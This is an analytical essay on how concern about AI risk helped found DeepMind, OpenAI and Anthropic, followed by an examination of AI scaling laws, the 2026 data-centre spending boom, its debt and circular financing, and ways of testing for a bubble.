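Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, as TIME (2023) recounts. At first he wanted to build a superhuman machine as soon as he could. Within a few years he had concluded that such a machine would probably kill everyone unless its makers first worked out how to give it the right goals, and the institute turned to that problem. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, gave the institute money. From 2006 the institute held a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit.

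Shane Legg, a computer scientist from New Zealand, belonged to the same circle. According to a reader's comment on *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, he had helped to popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", commented on the blog where Yudkowsky was publishing, and won a cash prize from the institute for his research. The commenter adds that Legg and his co-founder Demis Hassabis met Thiel through the 2010 summit, and that Thiel became DeepMind's first major investor. Yudkowsky tells the same story in one of his books, and he has no obvious reason to invent it, since he regrets the result.

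Legg was motivated partly by worry about AI, which he ranked first among the threats to humanity this century in a 2011 interview. Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and video-game designer with a doctorate in neuroscience, mainly wanted to build a general intelligence and use it to do science. *Book review*, an essay on Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, says Thiel was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because almost nobody else would. By late 2012 he had stopped because he found DeepMind too expensive and AI too mainstream. So the summit gave the founders access to a rare kind of investor when few others would have listened, though their need for one had begun to fade within about two years.

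Elon Musk invested too, he said, to keep an eye on AI rather than to earn a return. But DeepMind kept running short of money, and Hassabis disliked raising it. In January 2014 he and his co-founders sold the company to Google for a reported 400 to 650 million dollars, on condition that Google set up an ethics board.

### OpenAI and the fear of Google

Musk was alarmed that Google now owned DeepMind. That summer the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which drew on Yudkowsky's ideas. Bostrom argued that the first machine to far surpass human intelligence might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, and that its makers might fail to control it. Musk recommended the book and tweeted that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In a February 2015 blog post, Sam Altman, who ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, praised the book and described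 superhuman machine intelligence as potentially the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence (quoted in Project Flux's *A look back to Sam Altman’s AGI timeline*).

A reader of Bostrom could conclude that nobody should build such a machine, or that it matters enormously who builds it first. Altman took the second view. Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI made many of the founders' emails public, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them. On 25 May 2015 Altman told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was almost certainly no. If so, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would belong to the world through a non-profit. Drexler had reasoned similarly about assemblers, but he had no billionaire backer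 with whom to start a laboratory.

By June the plan's mission was to create the first general AI and use it to empower individuals, with safety as "a first-class requirement". Altman also had a letter calling for regulation, which he suggested releasing only after the laboratory was under way. Musk agreed to all of it. In November he wrote that he might have to spend less time on his other companies. He told Altman that if he really thought AI might soon be the greatest threat to humanity's survival, "then action should follow belief", according to The Verge's list of trial exhibits, reprinted in Techyes' *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026).

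Both sides in the lawsuit chose emails that helped their case, so the collection is partial. But the people involved wrote them to each other at the time, which makes the emails better evidence of motive than anything those people have said since. They leave little doubt that fear was the main reason Musk paid for OpenAI. He most feared that one company, or one man, would control AI. He described DeepMind's approach as "one-ring-to-rule-them-all", and the name he first suggested for the new laboratory was Freemind. In 2017 two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, reminded him that the goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship" and that he was worried Hassabis might create one.

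Yudkowsky had a different worry, that nobody knew how to control such a machine at all. That worry gives no reason to want a second laboratory, which would only add another group that could lose control. In a remark on the quotation site Quotewise, he calls OpenAI "basically the worst possible way of doing anything" and says it came out of a conference on AI disaster. Musk attended such a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 and afterwards gave 10 million dollars for safety research. The emails suggest that the decision to found a laboratory came some months later and had more to do with Google.

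#### A billion dollars, on paper

The founders also wanted to build AI themselves. They needed researchers to do this, and wrote their announcement to attract them. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk told them to announce $1 billion "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending", and promised to cover whatever other donors did not. According to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024), which relays OpenAI's figures, the non-profit eventually received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, together about a seventh of the sum announced.

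The announcement still attracted researchers, because they had to decide whether to join long before anyone could know how much money OpenAI would receive. Brockman first offered the founding team salaries of 175,000 dollars. Facebook had verbally offered one of them, Wojciech Zaremba, about 1.25 million dollars a year. On launch day, 11 December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone large counteroffers, and the founders raised salaries by 100,000 dollars. The team also received a small share in Y Combinator's start-ups that could have become valuable, but several people evidently accepted less than they could have earned elsewhere because they believed in the mission.

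Openness was part of that mission, but also a recruiting tool. In January 2016 someone wrote to Musk that publishing AI research might increase the danger. Sutskever replied that it would make sense to be less open as the laboratory got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes". Musk was also uneasy about where the project might lead. That April he asked Nvidia's chief executive for an early supercomputer and described OpenAI as a non-profit trying to develop safe AGI, "hopefully not paving the road to hell with good intentions".

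Fear of DeepMind made OpenAI's founders want more money. In February 2016 Musk guessed that DeepMind's chance of building a general intelligence would probably pass 10 per cent within two or three years, and added that it was far better to overestimate competitors than underestimate them. Someone who follows that rule will spend more than an accurate forecast would justify. By December he thought the non-profit structure might have been a mistake because it created too little urgency.

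Sutskever also came to put more weight on computing power. He told Musk in 2016 that powerful ideas mattered most and that large clusters of computers played a smaller part. In a July 2017 email that OpenAI (2024) published, he wrote that the simplest ideas about neural networks had been right all along and had only lacked fast enough hardware. He thought AGI might need less than $10 billion of hardware. OpenAI had about 600 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips used to train neural networks), and he wanted 5,000 as soon as possible.

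Donations were unlikely to pay for OpenAI's work on AGI. Brockman, Sutskever, Altman and Musk negotiated over a for-profit company in autumn 2017, and Musk wanted a majority of the shares and initial control. Brockman and Sutskever feared that he would also keep control of the AGI. They asked Altman whether AGI was his primary motivation and how it connected to his political goals. Musk left the board in February 2018, after predicting that OpenAI would certainly fail relative to Google. OpenAI created a profit-making arm in March 2019, and Microsoft invested a billion dollars that July. Musk sued in 2024, accusing the company of abandoning its mission, and a jury rejected his claims in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

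### The split that produced Anthropic

Worry about AI also brought people and money to OpenAI from outside Musk's circle. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Paul Christiano, who all worked on making AI safe, attended a dinner in 2015 at which the founders discussed the idea for OpenAI. In 2017 OpenAI received 30 million dollars from Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board, and the foundation hoped this would give it some influence over safety.

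Amodei became OpenAI's head of research. He left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela and several colleagues. They took the possibility that AI could devastate civilisation more seriously than Altman did, and they had come to distrust him, partly over how open he had been about the terms of the Microsoft deal. Amodei has since denied that they left because of the deal itself. Because they thought AGI might decide humanity's future, they saw a chief executive who told each person what they wanted to hear as a danger as well as a bad manager.

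Anthropic's founders also had positive reasons for starting the company. Several had worked on GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time, and on the scaling laws that predict how such models improve with size. They were confident that larger models would be far more capable, and they argued that safety researchers had to work on the most advanced ones. So they needed to build those models, which meant raising money and eventually selling products. Their reputation for caution also set them apart from OpenAI in the market.

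Anthropic's early money came mostly from people who shared its founders' fear of AI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had invested in DeepMind and funded research on AI risk for years, led the first round of 124 million dollars in 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency trader and effective altruist later convicted of fraud, led the next round, of 580 million dollars. Amazon and Google invested billions from 2023 for commercial reasons. Anthropic therefore has the strongest claim of the three laboratories to exist because of worry about AI, although it would not have existed without OpenAI.

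Windows Central's *OpenAI started as a countervailing force to Google* gives a short account of this history by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Hassabis planned to build AGI first and use his lead to make it safe. Musk, Altman and Sutskever founded OpenAI because they did not trust him with that much power. Some of OpenAI's staff later left to found Anthropic. Both times, people who agreed about the danger started another lab after disagreeing about who should be trusted with the technology.

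### The argument that warnings sped AI up

In February 2023 Altman tweeted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when the subject was barely respectable, and been important in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman added that Yudkowsky might one day "deserve the Nobel Peace Prize" for it. Digital Wala India's *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023) notes that this could be read as trolling, since Yudkowsky had cried at night over OpenAI's founding.

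Altman was probably teasing, but he also had an argument. He thinks the safest course is for AGI to come soon and for AI to improve gradually on the way, so that society has time to adapt. On that view, if Yudkowsky sped up work on AGI, he made the world safer. Yudkowsky thinks any speed-up leaves less time to work out how to make AGI safe before someone builds it.

In a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours (*Alexander Berger on improving global health and wellbeing*), Berger described a view that the physicist Michael Nielsen had expressed on Twitter. Nielsen thought that one of the biggest effects of effective altruists' concern about AI was to cause the creation of DeepMind and OpenAI and to accelerate AI as a whole. Berger worked at Open Philanthropy, which had given OpenAI $30 million. He said that Nielsen was not necessarily right and that faster progress was not clearly bad, but he raised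 the view because he had not seen effective altruists face up to the possibility.

Nielsen's claim needs correcting for DeepMind, because effective altruism hardly existed as a movement in 2010 and did not yet have its name. The people who helped DeepMind belonged to Yudkowsky's circle, and many in that circle had come to the subject because they found superhuman AI exciting.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote that people worried about AI had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that he would feel better about a world without these laboratories. He thought his community seemed to have had a "quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines", though he said he felt quite uncertain. The economist Tyler Cowen quoted him in Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community* and welcomed the influence that Habryka regretted. Cowen called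 the people warning of doom "de facto the greatest accelerationists". He expected their warnings to strengthen national security officials, because those officials see existential threats as their responsibility and are unlikely to want America to slow down.

Confessions like Habryka's deserve some weight, because people don't like to admit that they hastened a possible catastrophe. But taking the blame for an event also means claiming to have influenced it. Members of a small community know its dinners and introductions in detail and see much less of what happened inside Google, so they may unintentionally overestimate their influence.

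*The Toxoplasma of AI Doom and Capabilities?* describes how warnings about AI might draw people other than the founders into building or funding it. An engineer who hears that AI could destroy the world may decide that it is a fascinating problem, or that it is better to join the race. An investor may hear a description of a very powerful product. Progress in AI then makes the warnings more newsworthy. Yudkowsky, for example, got a TIME article and a TED talk only after the big advances. The evidence for the founders is good because their emails survive. The evidence for engineers and investors in general is thin, and the post relies mainly on Altman's tweet. One commenter asked for anything on the scale of the OpenAI and Anthropic foundings and got no answer there.

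### Why AI might have advanced anyway

Neural networks began to work well for reasons unrelated to fear of AI. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Sutskever and their supervisor Geoffrey Hinton won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Their program ran on graphics chips, which had been improving for years because of demand from video game players. Google bought their company the next year, and Facebook set up its own AI laboratory. Both companies had a lot to gain from better image search, translation and advertising.

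Google also had most of the resources. In 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, the company's main AI group, had around 100,000 GPUs and that Facebook had 15,000 to 20,000, while OpenAI had 600. That June eight researchers at Google published the transformer, the neural-network design on which OpenAI built its GPT models. Sutskever came to OpenAI from Google, where he would presumably have kept working on neural networks otherwise. Some of the money from Musk's circle only raised the pay of specialists whom several firms already wanted.

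Simon, Minsky and Good hoped for AGI decades before anyone founded an institute concerned with its dangers. The commenter who described Legg's ties to Yudkowsky's circle doubted that it had influenced him much, and thought that both came from the same milieu. Legg had written papers on machine intelligence with his supervisor, Marcus Hutter. Legg and Hassabis would have wanted to start DeepMind in any case, and might have found another wealthy backer, though perhaps later and with less money.

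Another LessWrong reader objected to blaming the people who gave the warning. The reader argued that nobody blames Einstein's 1905 paper for Hiroshima, and that even blaming his letter to Roosevelt would require working out what physicists would have done without it. The objection is sound about blame, but it doesn't settle whether the warning helped cause what followed, because people can set events in motion without doing anything wrong. The right way to measure the warning's effect is the reader's own test of asking what would have happened without it.

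The case against the replies rests mostly on Google's behaviour. Google had the transformer, the chips and the people, but it was slow to turn them into a product. Its researchers described a conversational program called Meena in January 2020, but it did not open a chatbot to the public until March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Google earns most of its money from search advertising, so it had good reason to hold back a product that makes mistakes and might replace search. DeepMind did not have that constraint, but according to *Book review* it underestimated scaling laws around 2019 and fell behind for a while. OpenAI's bet on ever larger language models was therefore not obvious even to rich and talented competitors.

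### Early or necessary

A laboratory is necessary for a result if nobody else would have produced it, but if someone else would have done so later, the laboratory only made it happen sooner. A hypothetical example shows how much this distinction matters. Suppose AGI needs 100 units of work, and researchers do 5 units a year until somebody proves that AI can earn large profits. Investment then rises, and they do 25 units a year. The three laboratories prove this after 7 years, when 35 units are done. The remaining 65 units take 2.6 years, so AGI arrives after 9.6 years.

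| When others would have proved that AI pays | AGI arrives without the laboratories | Time the laboratories saved |
|---|---|---|
| Year 8 | 10.4 years | 0.8 years |
| Year 10 | 12 years | 2.4 years |
| Year 15 | 16 years | 6.4 years |
| Never | 20 years | 10.4 years |

Each year of lead saves only 0.8 years because researchers would have done some of the work in that time anyway. If a shortage of chips held the later pace to 10 units a year, a year of lead would save half a year. The laboratories were necessary only in the last row, where the saving is more than ten times as large as in the first.

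ChatGPT is the closest real equivalent of the proof in year 7, and Google is the group most likely to have released something similar if OpenAI hadn't. Google had a working chatbot in early 2020, so it seems very likely that someone would have released one within a decade. It seems plausible that OpenAI brought the release forward by one to four years, which would bring AGI forward by somewhat less. But this is a guess about what Google's managers would have done without pressure from a competitor.

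The estimated speed-up also depends on which laboratories one imagines removing. If only OpenAI had never existed, DeepMind would still have been there. Without any of the laboratories that Yudkowsky's circle helped to start, Google would not have had DeepMind, and Musk would not have had his reason for founding OpenAI. Anthropic could not have done OpenAI's work in its place, because its founders learned much of what they knew at OpenAI. Since the laboratories' histories are linked in this way, adding up separate estimates of each one's speed-up would count some of the same years two or three times.

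### Whether the founders made AI safer

The founders' defenders argue that if AGI was coming anyway, it is better built by people who worry about it than by an advertising company or a hedge fund that does not. The laboratories hired safety researchers, and OpenAI's founders put safety into their plans from the start. Altman proposed a safety board as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous, and bylaws requiring the board's consent to release technology that could compromise humanity's safety. Cowen goes further and doubts there would be much money for safety research without rapid progress in AI.

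The founders' intentions did not reliably predict what the companies later did. Within five years of its founding, OpenAI had a for-profit arm and a large corporate investor, and many of its best-known safety researchers had left. Each new laboratory also gave the others another competitor, and Musk's emails show that a founder worried about safety can easily treat a competitor's progress as a reason to hurry.

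One technique shows how hard it is to separate the two effects. In 2017 Christiano, then at OpenAI, and colleagues there and at DeepMind trained a program using people's judgements about which of two behaviours they preferred. They wanted a way to give machines goals too complicated to write down, which is close to the problem Yudkowsky had been warning about. OpenAI later used the method to make its language models follow instructions, and it was a large part of why millions of people found ChatGPT pleasant enough to use.

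## AI scaling laws and the data-centre build-out, 2020–2026

Scaling laws are measured relationships between a model's error and its size, along with the computing power and data used to train it. They let a company estimate how much a larger model will improve before paying to train it. Several of Anthropic's founders had worked on scaling laws at OpenAI. In the third quarter of 2026, four American technology companies spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment, much of it for AI, and the case for that spending rests partly on scaling laws.

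### What the formula predicts

A language model reads a passage and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To measure its error, called the loss, researchers take the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, change the sign, and average over a large body of text. A loss of 2 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 13.5 per cent. The simplest scaling law is

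L = A × C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C is the compute (the number of arithmetic operations in training), A is a constant and α is a small positive number. If α is 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11 per cent. A hundred times the compute cuts it by 21 per cent. Halving it takes about a million times the compute.

Small reductions in loss add up over a long text. Cutting the loss from 2 to 1.78 raises the typical probability of the right token from 13.5 to about 17 per cent. Over a passage of 100 tokens, that makes the model billions of times as likely to produce exactly the right text. Writing a working program requires getting many tokens right in a row, so a modest fall in loss can greatly improve a model's performance on such a task. The scaling law does not predict which tasks will improve, or what customers would pay for them.

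A scaling law relates compute to error but contains no dates, whereas Moore's law became an industry schedule because firms could plan around a year. Believing in a scaling law does not change how much error a given amount of compute leaves, but it does affect how soon somebody buys that compute. A timeline based on a scaling law can therefore be self-fulfilling, even though the law itself cannot.

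### The 2020 and 2022 papers, and scaling now

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Dario Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI published the paper that made scaling laws famous. They trained language models of many sizes on varying amounts of text and found that the loss, a measure of prediction error, fell along a nearly straight line on logarithmic scales. The loss fell roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05. They advised increasing model size much faster than the amount of training text.

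In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that the earlier advice to grow models faster than their training data wasted compute. They trained more than 400 models and found that size and data should grow at about the same rate. Their model Chinchilla beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which was four times as large, using roughly the same compute. The relationship between compute and error therefore depends on how engineers train the model, and a better method can reduce error without new chips. Their formula also included a floor, because no model can fully predict what people write, and only the error above that floor shrinks with scale.

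Researchers in 2026 treat these papers as early results in a wider subject. Companies now also use compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems whose answers a computer can check, and for letting a finished model reason longer before it answers. Forecasters have partly replaced loss with measures that mean more to buyers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites the evaluation group METR's measure of how long a software task, in human working time, AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and more recent data suggest a faster rate.

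People still disagree about whether the scaling laws will keep holding, and whether scaling leads to AGI. Optimists note that the laws have held over several orders of magnitude and that nobody has given a good reason for them to fail at any particular size. Sceptics point out that good public text written by people is finite. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that models will have used it up some time between 2026 and 2032. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that language models lack a model of the world and cannot plan, however large they get. *The End of AI Exponentiation* (Kebande, 2026) adds electricity and cost to the obstacles but offers no new measurements of a slowdown, and models have kept improving. Investors don't need to settle these questions, because the next model can be profitable even if the scaling laws eventually fail or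 never lead to AGI.

### From a curve to an order for chips

A laboratory might train a series of models costing up to $10 million each, fit a curve to their losses, and predict that a $1 billion model would have a loss about 21 per cent lower than the $10 million model's. Its managers would then have to guess what customers would pay for the larger model, usually from sales of the previous one. Their budget would therefore depend on both a well-measured forecast of loss and a much less precise forecast of revenue.

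Companies building AI data centres have to place orders long before they train anything in them. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Meta has committed to invest 20 per cent of the expected $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas, and will start paying rent on them in 2028 and 2029. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet, which owns Google, had committed to $924 billion of future purchases.

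If suppliers accept the orders, the larger model eventually appears. If it is better than the last one, the managers take it as evidence for the next budget. This is Van Lente's promise-requirement cycle with unusually good measurements. But a better model does not show how much of the gain came from scale, because designs and training methods also improve between models, often in secret. It also does not show that the gain was worth the price.

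As with Moore's law, revenue from each step has to fund the next, but in AI the cost of each step rises much faster. Each further 11 per cent reduction in loss takes ten times as much compute as the last. Cheaper chips offset part of the increase, and growing revenue or investors have to cover the rest.

### Suppliers who have to believe the order

Suppose a memory-chip maker can build a factory for $20 billion. If AI companies buy everything they say they want, the factory brings in $30 billion over its life, after running costs. If they don't, it brings in $8 billion from phone and laptop companies. The maker should build only if it thinks the AI orders are at least 55 per cent likely to hold. An AI laboratory might sensibly invest for a 5 per cent chance of an enormous return, but its supplier earns the same modest profit whether AI transforms the economy or just sells well.

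Suppliers also have reason to doubt the orders themselves. Wang and Chen (2026) point out in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* that customers may order twice what they need in a shortage, and that the extra sales disappear when supply recovers. A customer can reassure a supplier by guaranteeing some purchases. If guarantees raise the factory's income in the bad case from $8 billion to $16 billion, the maker needs only a 29 per cent chance that the full orders will hold. Like these guarantees, commitments as large as Alphabet's shift part of the risk to the customer in return for earlier supply.

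Suppliers that want to build still can't do so quickly. The shortages Wang and Chen list include advanced chips, the packaging that joins them together, high-bandwidth memory (fast memory that sits beside the processor) and connections to the electricity grid. They cite an International Energy Agency projection that data centres' electricity use will rise from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, an increase equal to about what 50 large nuclear reactors would generate running nonstop for a year. Developers also have to wait for permits and deal with local opposition.

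In October 2026 Microsoft cut its spending plan for the year by $5 billion because other companies delivered capacity late. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts "We still have demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Delays like this slow the build-out and may limit a later glut. But a shortage also makes the forecast look better, because almost every chip sells at a high price while the shortage lasts. Shortages can end quickly, as Global Crossing found with undersea fibre.

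### The investor's arithmetic

Suppose investors can spend $100 billion for a 5 per cent chance of owning a company that AGI would make worth $5 trillion, and get nothing otherwise. The expected payoff is $250 billion, so the bet looks good even though they lose everything 19 times out of 20. On average, they would break even if the chance were 2 per cent and lose half their money if it were 1 per cent.

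AGI arrives once or not at all, so the investors have no track record to help them tell a 2 per cent chance from a 5 per cent chance. They have to decide whose forecast to trust, and a persuasive timeline that shifts their estimate by three percentage points can move $100 billion. Other assumptions matter just as much, and the table shows the probability of AGI at which the same bet breaks even when one of them changes.

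| Assumption | Break-even chance |
|---|---|
| The prize is $5 trillion, paid at once | 2% |
| The prize arrives in eight years, and investors want 10% a year | 4.3% |
| Four successful companies split the prize equally | 8% |
| Without AGI, the data centres still earn back $60 billion | 0.8% |

Investors should also count only the increase in the chance of success that their money brings. If the company already had a 4 per cent chance with its existing staff and chips, and $100 billion raises that to 5 per cent, the investment adds one percentage point to the chance of a $5 trillion payoff, which is worth $50 billion. The bet then loses money on average, even if every forecast in the original pitch is right.

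### Spending without believing in AGI

A company may spend just as much to avoid falling behind. Suppose a cloud company worth $2 trillion sees no chance of AGI but a 20 per cent chance that customers will move to rivals with more AI capacity, taking 30 per cent of its value with them. The expected loss is $120 billion, so it makes sense to spend $100 billion to prevent it.

If a cloud company and its main rival make the same calculation and each spend $100 billion on new capacity, their customers stay where they are and get most of the benefit through better or cheaper services. Wang and Chen describe part of the cloud companies' investment as defensive in this way, and warn that it can still destroy value if the new capacity earns too little. A single firm that believes in AGI can start such a race, and others may join without sharing its belief.

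### Budgets, revenue and debt in 2026

Fitzgerald, who follows these budgets on his blog, estimates that the four companies' combined capital spending was about $250 billion in 2024. The companies plan to spend nearly three times as much in 2026.

| Company | 2026 plan in January | 2026 plan in October | Spent July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $79 billion |
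| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $51 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion | $45 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | $35 billion |
| Total | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion | $210 billion |

The totals include things other than AI. Amazon's cloud division, for example, accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion. Fitzgerald thinks a combined total of $1 trillion is likely in 2027.

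Sales of cloud computing and chips are growing quickly. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in a year, and revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew by 48 per cent. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips, had revenue of $96 billion in the three months to July 2026 and, according to Xinhua, $116 billion in the next three. But capital spending has grown faster than the cash available to pay for it. The four companies had $62 billion left after capital spending in the year to September, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Google's older search business also slowed, and Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13 per cent the day after it reported its results.

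A rising share of AI investment relies on long-term debt and complex off-balance-sheet arrangements, Eren (2026) writes in *Building AI on credit* for the Bank for International Settlements. According to the US Federal Reserve's November 2026 financial stability report, summarised by 樊 (2026) in *美联储重磅报告*, borrowers had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. This debt made up about 31 per cent of the year's bond issues by highly rated non-financial companies, up from less than 6 per cent.

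Seven large technology companies had more than $800 billion of ordinary debt by the middle of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). They also had about $3 trillion of leases, contracts and guarantees that do not appear on their balance sheets as debt, according to Lichtenberg's *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout* (2026). The Bank of England put the combined debt and commitments of the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest cloud data centres, at a similar sum of slightly more than $4 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026).

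Under these arrangements, fewer people have to believe the forecast. An insurer that lends for one of Meta's data centres needs to believe only that Meta will pay the rent. The expectations of a few companies can therefore direct the savings of people who have no opinion about AI. Of the financial specialists the Fed surveyed for its November report, 87 per cent named AI as a risk to financial stability, up from 50 per cent in May, according to *美联储金融稳定报告预警AI相关风险* (赵, 2026).

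### Suppliers that fund their customers

Suppose a chip maker buys $10 billion of shares in an AI laboratory, and the laboratory spends the money on chips that cost the maker $3 billion to produce. The maker reports $10 billion of sales and a $7 billion profit, but its cash has fallen by $3 billion. The profit is real only if the laboratory sells enough services to outside customers to give the shares value. Otherwise, the maker has given away chips that cost it $3 billion and recorded them as sales.

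Critics use the term circular financing for deals in which a company invests in its own customers. *Nvidia Is the Central Bank to AI's Circular Economy* (Uberti, Mollica and Galkina 2026, Wall Street Journal) reports that Nvidia has struck at least 293 deals since 2023 and built an investment portfolio of more than $100 billion. Nvidia owns 10 per cent of CoreWeave, a cloud company that buys its chips and rents them out. Amazon and Alphabet likewise own stakes in Anthropic, which buys computing power from both. The economist Dean Baker sees nothing wrong with a company investing in a promising customer, but he argues in *Circular Financing Doesn't End with Nvidia* (2026) that these stakes also persuaded other investors to put money into Anthropic. Some of that money then came back to Amazon and Alphabet as sales.

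Chip makers also guarantee the value of their chips. When a smaller cloud company borrows to buy chips and offers them as security, the manufacturer may promise the lender to make up the difference if their value falls below an agreed price. The manufacturer would have to pay when demand for its own products was weakest. Its losses would then be much like those on the equipment makers' loans in the fibre boom. An investment in the customer's shares is safer for the customer than a loan, because the customer does not have to repay it.

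Announced deals can be much larger than the contracts eventually signed. In July 2026 there were reports of $600 billion in financing between Nvidia and OpenAI. The agreement they signed in August was a $105 billion guarantee, according to *Is there an AI bubble?*, Francis's public log of such deals. For a month, anyone planning a power station or a chip factory could have relied on a figure nearly six times too high.

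Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, left suddenly in November 2026. His interim successor, Colette Kress, said the company still had to decide whether these were the right investments. Baker expects demand for Nvidia's chips to fall sharply if its new leaders are less willing to finance customers. That seems plausible for companies like CoreWeave, but less so for the hyperscalers, which have their own cash and can sell bonds.

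### Reading the spending as a forecast

Sarma and colleagues treat the big companies' investment as an implicit forecast, on the grounds that people who risk money on a belief probably hold it. They use a figure of more than $300 billion a year, from plans for 2025, and compare it with the roughly $500 million that Cyc, an ambitious attempt to write down common-sense knowledge as rules, received over a decade. The comparison would hardly change with DARPA's Strategic Computing programme in place of Cyc. (Language models drafted most of the RAND text, under the direction of human researchers who checked it.)

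The review gives three caveats about treating this investment as evidence for the forecasts. The companies that invest most are often the ones that make the boldest predictions, so their spending does not independently confirm those predictions. They may also be spending because they fear falling behind a rival. A handful of very rich companies have few other investments as attractive, so the amounts they spend may reflect how much cash they hold as well as how confident they are in the forecasts.

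A stronger objection follows from the invented examples above. An investor who gives AGI a 5 per cent chance and a cloud company that gives it none can both rationally spend $100 billion, so the sum alone does not reveal the belief behind it. Executives' statements to shareholders offer some further evidence. By Fitzgerald's count, executives at Amazon and Google did not mention superintelligence on their quarterly calls in October 2026. Amazon talked about cloud customers instead, and said its cloud business could grow by more than 40 per cent in each of the next two years. Executives may privately expect more than they tell Wall Street, though Brown and Michael found the reverse among scientists.

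The AI laboratories' commitments reveal more about their expectations, because the laboratories have no large older business to protect. Francis reports that Anthropic has $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. About half falls due before the end of 2030, or more than $100 billion a year, while Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter was $17 billion, equivalent to $68 billion a year. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. Its contracts are consistent with that forecast, but also with a belief that sales of ordinary AI tools will keep growing very fast.

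### Whether it is a bubble

Economists use "bubble" for a price that expected future income cannot justify and that holds up mainly because buyers hope to resell for more. Wang and Chen write this as P = F + B, where P is the price, F the fundamental value (what the future income is worth today) and B the bubble. F is hard to observe, so they propose several different tests for B.

Wang and Chen's most direct test subtracts the natural logarithm of the estimated fundamental value from that of the price. They call the difference residual exuberance. A share priced at $150 with an estimated value of $100 scores 0.41. If the analyst then assumes that chips wear out sooner and lowers the estimate to $75, the score rises to 0.69 although the price has not changed. The result depends heavily on the assumptions, so they want analysts to use several scenarios.

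A second family of tests, SADF and GSADF, uses only price data. Analysts test whether a higher price at the start of a period by itself predicts a larger rise during that period. In an ordinary market it does not. If it does, the growth is explosive, and repeating the test over many start and end dates shows when it began. However, explosive growth in income produces the same pattern, and Nvidia's income has grown very fast.

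Another method, the log-periodic power law, fits a curve in which prices accelerate towards a critical date while oscillating at ever shorter intervals. This can detect buying driven by other buyers' enthusiasm, but the fit is unstable and gives false alarms. A newer version adds measures of hype from news and other text. Wang and Chen would also track share issues, fund flows and mentions of AI on earnings calls, which matter most when they grow faster than income.

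The last test is whether the buildings and chips can pay for themselves. Yearly AI revenue has to cover depreciation (the cost of the equipment divided by its useful life), running costs and a return on the capital. A rough estimate can treat the four companies' whole 2026 budget, about $730 billion, as AI spending. Alphabet depreciates servers and networking equipment, about 65 per cent of its technical spending, over six years. If the other companies had the same mix and schedule, and buildings lasted 20 years, depreciation would be $92 billion a year. With a 10 per cent return of $73 billion and running costs of perhaps $50 billion, a single year's investment would need about $215 billion of revenue a year. If the chips lasted three years, it would need nearly $300 billion.

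Wang and Chen explain how to run these tests but do not run them. In May 2026 they concluded from other people's evidence that AI is a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". They think chip makers and cloud companies have the most support from actual income. They see more risk in the valuations of private AI laboratories, in speculative data-centre projects and in start-ups that sell a thin layer of software on top of someone else's model.

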